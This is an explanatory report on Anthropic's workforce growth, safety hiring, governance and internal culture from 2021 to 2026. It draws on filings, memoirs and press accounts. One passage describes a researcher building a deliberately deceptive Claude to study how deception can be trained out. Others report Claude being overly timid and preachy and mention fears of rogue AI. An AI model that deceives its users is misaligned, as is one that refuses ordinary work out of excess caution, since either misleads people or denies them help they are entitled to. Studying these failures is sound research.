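# Anthropic's workforce growth, safety hiring and internal culture, 2021 to 2026

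## Anthropic's founding and the evidence about its culture

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence (AI) company based in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can hold a conversation, write software or work through a task on a computer. The company's chatbot, coding agent and office-work agent all run on these models. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, which pay for each token, or fragment of text, that the models process. Daily Sabah put Anthropic's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

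Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021, and none of them has left. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had run OpenAI's safety team. Daniela Amodei, the president and Dario's younger sister, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. *Five things to know about Anthropic*, in The New Indian Express, lists the other founders as Jared Kaplan, a physicist who is now chief science officer; Chris Olah, a researcher; Sam McCandlish, the chief architect; Tom Brown, who oversees the computing infrastructure; and Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who heads the company's public benefit work.

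Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements with its leadership about how to build AI. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, the founders say they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they took safety too lightly. Some of these former employees also said that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had clashed personally.

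### Terms and commitments

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through their own behavior. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. In 2023, for example, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was trying to build a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users, so that colleagues could learn which training methods would remove the deception. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic's founders take existential risk from AI seriously, yet the company is a frontier lab.

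The company's explanation is the "race to the top", the theory that a successful, careful company at the frontier pushes its rivals to raise their safety standards. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that useful safety research requires the most capable models, that commercial success helps to pay for them, and that rivals will only feel pressure from a company that is viable both technically and commercially. In a comment reprinted in Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender*, Dario Amodei expressed the hope that Anthropic's existence would cause other organisations to "become more like us".

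There is some evidence for the theory. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties required safeguards to its models' capabilities. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a review of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Critics find the theory too convenient. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us*, called the logic circular and asked why an explosive improvement in AI would be any safer if it happened first at Anthropic. Critics in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic's leaders had quietly walked back safety commitments and that applicants should treat the company as a normal frontier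 lab.

The original policy required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The company also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must legally balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But as Anthropic conceded, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so the public cannot hold them to that purpose. To address this, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and are not allowed to hold company stock directly.

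The trust's power is limited. The seven founders hold a single special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the share rules that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against the founders, and the mission depends a good deal on what the founders and employees believe.

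### Five signs of a safety identity

Anthropic grew from its original seven people to about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026. Its leaders still claim that safety comes first in whom the company hires, what it builds and what it will give up. That claim is the company's safety identity, and the central question is what evidence would show whether it has held or weakened as Anthropic, which was founded out of worry about AI, kept building frontier AI.

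Growth alone cannot show whether commercial aims have pushed safety aside, because whether people see it as part of the plan or as the failure itself depends on whether they already accept the race to the top. Things that would look different if safety had been pushed aside are more useful evidence. Outsiders can at least partly observe five of them: who is hired, why people stay, what they say inside the company, what former employees are allowed to say outside it, and what the company gives up for safety.

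Hiring is the easiest evidence of culture to observe. According to Nolan, most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and that treats AI risk as a high priority. If the safety identity has held, people who joined because of the risks should still make up a sizeable share of the staff and have a say over products as well as research. The number of safety researchers can mislead, because it may rise every year while their share of the workforce falls. Hiring salespeople and accountants doesn't prove that the safety identity has declined, since a company with billions of dollars in revenue needs them.

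Retention is harder to interpret, because employees may stay out of devotion to the mission or to earn more shares, and a retention rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the 5,300 employees are millionaires after the share listing. Cases where the two motives conflict are more informative, such as when an employee turns down a much larger offer from a rival or resigns on principle and forfeits shares.

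A company that identifies itself with safety needs staff who can tell their leaders that they are wrong. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic describing its culture to investors as "low-ego" and "truth-seeking". Outsiders can rarely check this, but they got some evidence in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, by then the head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed in public that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. A manager who can write this under his own name probably speaks openly at work too, although a company can easily tolerate frank talk if its leaders never act on it.

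Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, unless they have signed a nondisparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company. Sometimes a second term forbids them to mention the clause. Readers therefore cannot infer much from former employees' silence without knowing what they signed. Anthropic's own terms came up in a 2024 exchange between McCandlish and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. The exchange appears in the *‘Anthropic’ directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website.

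The last and most demanding sign is what Anthropic gives up, and the company can point to several examples. It told investors it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, although they would have been commercially attractive. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. It also delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported from the prospectus, the registration document for selling shares to the public.

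These examples are not equally convincing. Anthropic said it skipped image and video to save computing power for its research and safety priorities, but a company with no interest in safety might have made the same choice to concentrate on its best product. The dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 involved a clearer sacrifice. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defense secretary directed that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. But the dispute concerned how a customer would use the model and had little to do with whether Anthropic would slow its own development. The withdrawn promise to pause counts against the company on that question.

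### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Evidence about these signs varies widely in quality. As a rule of thumb, when sources disagree about a fact, a securities filing deserves the most weight, followed by signed testimony, company statements, anonymous reports and outside estimates. But a filing is nearly useless for learning what people say in meetings, for example, and an anonymous employee may be the best source for that.

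The filing comes first because investors can sue over a material misstatement in it. That makes Anthropic's figures for staff, shares and executive pay about as solid as company figures get. But a prospectus is also meant to sell shares, so its descriptions of culture deserve no more trust than an advertisement. Its warnings need care too, including the one that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Jay Ritter, a scholar of share listings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Disclosing a danger makes it harder for investors to sue over it later. Anthropic's list is still long compared with SpaceX's, which took up 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.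 Despite the list's length, thezvi complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger so that Anthropic will sound like a normal company.

Signed testimony, such as Coxon's or Hubinger's, covers matters that no filing does. The witnesses put their reputations behind it, and others can check what jobs they held and when. Its weakness is that the people who choose to speak may not be representative. People who resign may be unusually unhappy, and those who leave contentedly seldom publish an essay about it. People who stay hold equity, so criticizing the company could cost them money.

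Money may not be the main source of bias. In the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about leaving a large grantmaker for the company, one holder of Anthropic equity listed other sources: a social circle, a stable high-status job, a fear of hurting people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know. The commenter felt sure that the value of the shares contributed only a "tiny tiny fraction". People can't measure their own bias that precisely, but the list is a useful warning that selling the shares would not remove the other pressures.

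Confidentiality agreements limit what current and former employees can say, so even those willing to talk may have to omit details that outsiders would need to verify their accounts. Testimony is most persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a former employee praises the company or a current one criticises it. Hubinger's statement only half meets this standard, because Anthropic has always justified its existence partly by warning about AI.

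Anthropic's own statements are the best record of what it intended and promised, and many are dated, so readers can compare them with what happened later. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Put the mission first" among the company's values, which sets a standard but does not show that anyone meets it. Company statements tend to praise the company and omit its failures, so admissions are stronger evidence than boasts. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected and had done little to create agreement about AI risks.

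Anonymous reports rank lower because readers cannot judge the motives of people they cannot identify, or tell whether two articles rely on the same person. Nolan reported, based on three former employees and two people familiar with the company, that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five sources are enough to show that some insiders hold this view, but not how common it is among more than 5,000 people, and reporters tend to hear from people with grievances. Still, dismissing such reports would be a mistake, because anonymity may be the only safe option for someone under a confidentiality agreement.

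Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, estimated that Anthropic had 1,097 employees "as of 2025", without giving a month. Dario Amodei had said in November 2024 that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year. At that pace, a headcount can be too low by hundreds of people within a few months.

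## 2021 to 2023: a small staff drawn from the AI safety community

Anthropic spent its first two years mainly on research. When it raised its first $124 million in May 2021, Dario Amodei said the company would "concentrate on research in the immediate term". The founding team had experience in both making AI more powerful and studying its dangers. Anthropic (2021) listed the team's earlier work, including GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The list also included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and research on learning from human preferences.

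Anthropic raised a much larger round of $580 million in April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Anthropic then had around 40 people and planned to expand that year. Daniela Amodei said the company was working to ensure that it had the culture and governance to stay responsible as it grew.

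### Recruits and research

Some early recruits from the AI safety community had changed careers to work on AI safety. Dustin Li, an engineer, had worked in disaster response. After consulting 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group, he concluded he might do more good at Anthropic.

Anthropic was short of engineers in late 2021. *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a recruiting post from that time, described the company as "bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent", where "aligned" presumably meant sharing its goals. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and encouraged anyone who could write a substantial addition to a major machine-learning library to apply. Jones (2021), in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, also sent the pitch beyond safety circles, to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. That short message mentioned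 AI safety but asked only for the coding skill, because "this is what all our research reduces to".

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the company's research into three areas. Capabilities research made models better at any task, and Anthropic generally did not publish it for fear of speeding up the field. "Alignment capabilities" research developed training methods to make models more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tested whether those methods worked and looked for their limits.

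Safety and product work overlapped. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes a chatbot better behaved and also easier to sell. Safety researchers often argued about whether this was really safety research, and Anthropic believed it was. Any count of the company's safety staff in 2022 therefore depends on whether it includes the people who worked on this method.

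The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. Employees feared that people would misuse it. The company began deploying Claude only once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Tom Brown, one of the founders, later said that the argument both for and against releasing Claude was that it could be a really big deal. His remark suggests that the founders knew they might be giving up a large market, which makes this one of the better early examples of a sacrifice for safety, although a staff of about forty might have struggled to run a mass-market chatbot anyway.

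### Vendrov's memoir

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (October 2026) is Ivan Vendrov's detailed account of working at the company from October 2022 to May 2023. He wrote it largely from memory. The dialogue gives the gist of what people said, and he changed some pronouns and identifying details. He held a junior role for a short time, and he warns readers not to take his experience as a description of "what Anthropic is like". Emotionally intense moments dominate the memoir, partly because he remembers them best and partly because sharing them does not violate the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he signed. It is therefore much better evidence of how the company felt to him than of how it made decisions.

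Vendrov had been a software engineer at Google for more than five years and had tried running a startup. He was leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team when an Anthropic co-founder took him aside. Vendrov said the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder disagreed. He said serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and had their trust. Vendrov looks back on this as the moment he decided to join. A recruiter also asked whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he said yes.

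He remembers about forty people on two floors of an ugly, rather cramped building in San Francisco's Financial District. The company's own count six months earlier was also about forty, so his number may be a little low if hiring had gone to plan.

At lunch, someone said they were all at Anthropic because they were worried about existential risk. One of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the subject changed. Fear of catastrophe was evidently the expected reason for working there, but people could admit to a different one.

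By November Vendrov had lost much of his motivation. He had expected to help set the strategy for using Claude beneficially, but others had already made most of the decisions. Anthropic was pursuing what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support. The company planned to use the revenue to help it raise more money for bigger models and more research.

Vendrov also did not see how Anthropic's approach of training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless would scale. The company publicly acknowledged a similar doubt in March 2023, while he still worked there. It wrote that existing methods might be largely sufficient if AI safety proved easy, but that the problem might also be unsolvable. Vendrov was more pessimistic than the company about its chosen methods.

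One evening the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef and unlimited sushi. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack that the meal had made him uncomfortable. "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar," he wrote, and said he would prefer rice and beans. But the kitchen stocked some of the best croissants in the country, and a colleague began bringing in a massage therapist, whose appointments filled almost as soon as they appeared.

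In December a friend told Vendrov that he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic, and he agreed. He felt intuitively that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments. He resolved to work harder and find better evidence, and then fell very ill over Christmas.

In the new year an FBI agent warned staff at a company-wide meeting that several foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them. Around the same time, Vendrov complained to his manager that he could not work on the projects he believed in. The manager advised him to work longer hours so that he could do both those projects and the ones Anthropic needed.

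One night Vendrov was awake at two in the morning, worrying about a Twitter post in which someone asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the character of a traumatized bureaucrat. Vendrov thought corporate customers and governments wanted workers like that, and he feared a world full of them. He ended up on the phone with the person who wrote the post, and later with that person's friend, who said he did not trust the co-founder who had recruited Vendrov. Vendrov considered reporting the second call to the security team, but he could not recall sharing anything confidential.

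NDTV reports that Vendrov resigned in April 2023 and that he wrote in his journal that he did not feel safe at Anthropic. He left before reaching the equity cliff, the minimum period of service before an employee earns any shares. A friend was impressed that he had quit after eight months without waiting for it, though the account is approximate, since an October start would make it closer to seven. Vendrov said he had been so absorbed in other things that he had not thought about the equity.

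Jacob Coxon also left without any equity when he resigned in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he was two months short of vesting. He cited this as a reason to believe him, because he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Vendrov is a more credible witness for the same reason, but his departure was not a deliberate financial sacrifice, since by his own account he never weighed the money.

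The memoir also praises the company. Vendrov calls his colleagues brilliant and the leadership "very responsive to criticism", and he approved of testing ideas by experiment. When he asked Dario Amodei a machine-learning question at an office happy hour, Amodei gave a long, excited explanation, pausing to check that he was following. Vendrov came away thinking that Amodei was an earnest nerd like himself. He gives personal reasons for his unhappiness too. A long relationship had just ended when he joined, and he was still tired from his startup.

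### The New York Times visit

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent several weeks at Anthropic, which then had 160 employees, before it released Claude 2 in July 2023. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023), Roose wrote that he had expected optimism about AI's potential but found dread. Some employees compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. One employee often had trouble falling asleep because he worried about AI. Another estimated a 20% chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within the next decade.

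Roose also found many effective altruists among the early hires, but Jared Kaplan told him that many people had joined thinking AI was important while doubting the long-term dangers, and became concerned once they saw how quickly the models were improving. Ben Mann, whom Roose described as another co-founder, was the least worried person he met. Mann expected language models to do far more good than harm, and Roose later found that many of Mann's colleagues were similarly optimistic. They worried obsessively about alignment but believed it could be solved.

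This fits Vendrov's description of lunch conversations fairly well. Both writers describe people discussing catastrophe over meals, and both say some employees had joined for reasons other than concern about it. If Kaplan was right, the work itself led some doubters to start worrying, so employees' reasons for joining don't reliably show what they believed a year later.

Their accounts differ more on commercial work. Roose watched engineers finish a new chat interface and plan for a surge of users that might overload the servers. He also reported that Claude 2 had taken months to release, partly because the company's red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave before the public can, kept finding new dangers. Vendrov complained that the company had chosen the wrong work in the first place, a problem that careful testing before a launch would not have solved.

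Roose and Vendrov also both noticed Claude's timidity. Roose found the chatbot dull and preachy, and it often seemed to him scared to say anything. He thought this was a tolerable side effect of caution and even found Anthropic's anxiety reassuring, but Vendrov thought a timid, rule-following assistant was itself dangerous.

Roose had unusual access, but the company had invited him, and its employees knew they were talking to a reporter. He noted that their fear of AI had helped the company's image, and that some skeptics suspected AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to promote their products. Vendrov owned no Anthropic shares when he wrote his account years later, although he now works at another AI company, the image generator Midjourney. Neither account is neutral, but their biases differ and both portray the staff as sincere, which makes it hard to believe that the worry was mainly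 a performance.

### Tensions at forty people

Several conflicts that might look like products of Anthropic's later growth began while the company was small. The lunch exchange, the doubts about customer support and the sushi dinner all come early in Vendrov's account, when he remembers the staff being about forty. His unease about commercial work dates from November 2022, and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. If he has the timing right, Anthropic was already seeking business customers before ChatGPT showed how large the market could be. The conflicts came from its strategy of selling frontier models to pay for safety research, which creates the same pressure whether the company has forty employees or five thousand.

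Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, objected to that strategy in 2023, telling Roose that a developer who truly believed language models posed an existential risk should stop building more advanced ones. Amodei replied that the danger and its solution were often linked, because a more capable model can also be better at recognizing harmful requests. He added that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. Roose found the second argument less convincing because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure even when safety hurts its competitive position.

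*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the early researchers sped up AI development from the beginning while offering flawed safety rationales. On this view, growth did not corrupt the company, because there was no safer early period. The founders' work on GPT-3 and scaling laws supports the charge, but the decision to hold Claude back in 2022 counts against it, because a group that simply wanted faster progress would have had little reason to wait.

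Growth could still have made these conflicts harder to manage. In a company of forty, a founder who disliked a lavish dinner could tell everyone the next morning, and a junior employee could ask the chief executive a question over drinks. But easy access gave Vendrov little influence. He found the leaders responsive to criticism, yet he lost every argument and never got the work he had hoped to do.

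## 2024: safety researchers arrive from OpenAI and other employers

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI called both the problem and the team superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The company publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Lawfare pointed out that this was a large commitment for a business whose main expense is computing.

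Both leaders left in the middle of May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike explained his decision in a series of posts on X (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 17 May 2024). He had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership, and he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, and had begun doing so weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

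The evidence on computing power favours Leike. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the 20% pledge, citing five anonymous people familiar with the team's work. Leike had made the same complaint under his own name. The five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Lawfare went further and concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. That is harder to establish, because some of the team's former members continued similar work elsewhere in the company. In a 2026 New Yorker profile, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman attributed the departures of safety researchers to his "vibes", which he said didn't really fit with much of traditional AI safety.

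Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. He announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) with a new team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Scalable oversight is the study of ways to supervise an AI on tasks too difficult for people to judge unaided, for example by having another AI point out mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and test whether it learns the task those judgements were meant to teach or only copies their errors. Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do the alignment research itself.

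Leike reported to Jared Kaplan, and Data Phoenix wrote that Anthropic's existing scalable-oversight researchers were expected to report to Leike as the team took shape. He was already recruiting. The plan to put existing staff under him suggests that Anthropic wanted more than publicity from hiring him. In late 2025 Observer still listed him as the leader of alignment science, under Kaplan.

### Arrivals and departures, 2024 to 2026

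More of OpenAI's safety staff left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By his count, about 16 remained in August. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Goldman's article, *Exodus at OpenAI*, names ten of those who had left but does not say where they went, so it doesn't show how many joined Anthropic.

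One of the ten was John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, who announced in August 2024 that he was moving to Anthropic. He had been OpenAI's head of alignment science and had helped lead the team that turned its raw models into ChatGPT, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*. He wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) reported that he told colleagues he was not leaving for lack of support, so his move doesn't corroborate Leike's complaint.

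Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months. In February 2025, two anonymous sources told Fortune (2025) that he was joining a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He did not answer the magazine's questions, and his reasons for leaving remain unclear.

Durk Kingma, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in October 2024 from Google, where he had worked since leaving OpenAI in 2018. He said that Anthropic's approach to developing AI resonated with his own beliefs. Silicon Republic's *Yet another OpenAI co-founder joins Anthropic, this time Durk Kingma* noted that he gave no details of his new role, so it is difficult to count him as a safety hire.

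Nicholas Carlini's reasons are much better documented. Carlini, who studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he believed research on security flaws should be open by default, and that DeepMind's leaders had made such papers increasingly hard to publish. He spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his view. They kept work on better models and products private but thought safety research should be published. He acknowledged that he had received assurances other recruits might not get, and he still held that one should "never trust a company completely", including Anthropic. He committed to one year but was still there more than a year later. In 2026 Willison, a software developer who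 blogs about AI, named him among the Anthropic staff reportedly meeting the Commerce Department, along with Dave Orr, a former engineering director at Google DeepMind who had become Anthropic's head of safeguards.

In January 2026 Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic from OpenAI, where she had spent three years and founded the Model Policy research team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she had led research on how a chatbot should respond when users seem emotionally dependent on it or mentally unwell. She now reports to Leike, who was hired to study the control of superhuman systems. Her own specialty is harm to present-day users. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, had also come from OpenAI.

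Several Google researchers followed in June 2026, and Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic* reported on four of them. Only Arthur Conmy, a senior research engineer, said he was going to work on AI safety. The others were John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structures of proteins, and his former collaborators Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. Jumper will probably not start until 2027, because British contracts can impose long waits before a researcher joins a competitor. In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined the pre-training team, where his job is to make the models more capable. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) described the team as responsible for the huge training runs that give Claude its core abilities.

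Staff have moved in the other direction too. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from an Anthropic safety team as its head of preparedness, responsible for anticipating the dangers of new models. Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* that the advertised base salary was up to $555,000. Not all of OpenAI's safety leaders end up at Anthropic. PYMNTS (2026) reported in *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, resigned in July 2026. His predecessor had gone to Thinking Machines, Murati's company.

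Anthropic still seems to gain more people than it loses, at least from Google. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) includes an analysis of research and advanced engineering staff by the data company Zeki. Of those who left DeepMind over the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki relied on public information and did not count safety researchers separately, so its figures measure Anthropic's general appeal. Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan reasons for the departures including low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public.

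That last reason makes the later moves harder to interpret. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion by June 2026. Someone who joined in 2026 to work on safety may be as sincere as Leike was in 2024, but the job also offered a stake in a company that was clearly heading for a stock market listing.

### Carlsmith's argument for joining

Joe Carlsmith has set out the case for working at Anthropic, and his doubts about it, more fully than any of these recruits. He is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He led a team there that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on 3 November 2025, shortly before starting the new job. He was to help write Claude's constitution, which describes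 the character and values the model should have.

His argument has four premises:

1. A frontier company can do useful things that are difficult or impossible for outsiders. It can test alignment methods on the newest models, demonstrate alarming behaviour to the public and lawmakers, and set standards for the industry.
2. Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and their value outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race.
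3. The constitution may matter a great deal as AI systems gain influence, and his background suits him to work on it.
4. He would learn how frontier development really works, and could leave if the move proved to be a mistake.

He concluded that the job was worth trying, while saying he was not sure it was the right decision.

Carlsmith's argument depends heavily on his premise about Anthropic's overall effect. He supported it by imagining the AI industry with and without the company, and he felt worse about the world without it. He conceded in a footnote that a fair comparison must also account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If several hundred capable people would otherwise be strengthening nonprofits, governments and other labs, the world without Anthropic looks considerably better. He was also wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic taking good actions at a crippling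 commercial cost.

He did not think the argument depended on this premise alone. He acknowledged that someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually add to the harm, but said a particular person's work can still reduce it. He gave Hubinger and another safety researcher, Ethan Perez, as examples of people whose presence at Anthropic seemed to him good and ethically right. This reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on people's judgement of their own usefulness, where self-deception is most likely.

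Other critics might accept that safety people should work inside AI companies but still doubt the value of this job. They might argue that most of the danger of misalignment comes from an AI that disobeys its constitution, so improving the text does little good. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this, but answered that a model might follow its instructions and still cause a catastrophe, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he wished for. He also thought that the line between obedience and disobedience would often be unclear, and that the text could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

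Another view is that safety-minded people should try to slow or stop frontier development, which AI companies have every reason to resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but he argued that somebody has to use the time a pause provides to learn how to make the systems safe. Companies can also help bring about restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* suggested that Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Carlsmith's argument shows that work inside a company can be useful, but not that it is the better use of his own time. He chose not to explain publicly how he compared the two.

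#### Endorsement and independence

Carlsmith worried that people would read his move to Anthropic as a stronger endorsement than he intended and trust the company too much. He did endorse it to a degree, because he felt better about its attitude to safety than about that of some competitors. But he also wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in the disaster. He added that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He did not say that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some competitors would carry on regardless, but he thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race.

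Few new employees write so bluntly about the company that has just hired them. Anthropic's communications staff saw Carlsmith's essay before he published it, so the company's leaders evidently tolerate blunt criticism. But many more people will hear that he works there than will read his reservations. One commenter thought the essay read like a full justification for refusing the job. Another replied that Carlsmith found the objections weaker than the first commenter did.

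Working at Anthropic could also limit what Carlsmith says, so he agreed on terms in advance. He needs approval for public writing about his work at the company, but may otherwise write freely about AI as long as he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. He acknowledged that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time could silence him even without a rule, and said he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

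The harder problem is that Carlsmith might adopt his colleagues' beliefs. He pointed out that he had published his main views before joining, so readers can compare them with what he writes later. He also planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. But he would not promise to resist every shift toward the company's views, because some of those shifts might be correct. That is sensible, but it means that neither he nor anyone else can reliably tell whether he changed his mind because he learned something or because he conformed.

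Carlsmith intended to live in a way that would let him comfortably leave or watch his shares lose their value. A reader asked why someone helping to decide how a model should behave would accept equity at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He cited the good he could do by donating it, as well as his own security, freedom and family. He would accept the shares for now and might give them up later. He also saw a practical problem with asking only safety staff to refuse equity. If safety work paid much less than work on capabilities, talented researchers who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to choose capabilities.

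By 2026 Carlsmith described himself as working on Claude's values at Anthropic.

### Effects on the rest of the field

So few people specialize in AI safety that even a few dozen job changes can matter. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people responsible for making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Nobody has a reliable figure for Anthropic's share of them. Some people in the safety community put it above half when they weight researchers by skill, but the weighting is subjective and others dispute the result.

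Anthropic also recruits people at the start of their careers. Its Fellows program pays engineers and researchers to work on safety questions with guidance from its staff. Anthropic said that over 80% of the first group produced papers and over 40% later joined the company full-time. The program presumably enlarges the field by training people who might not have entered it, and gives Anthropic an early chance to hire them. Some people with safety training go on to other work, including a few graduates of MATS, an independent training program for alignment researchers, who have joined Anthropic's pre-training team.

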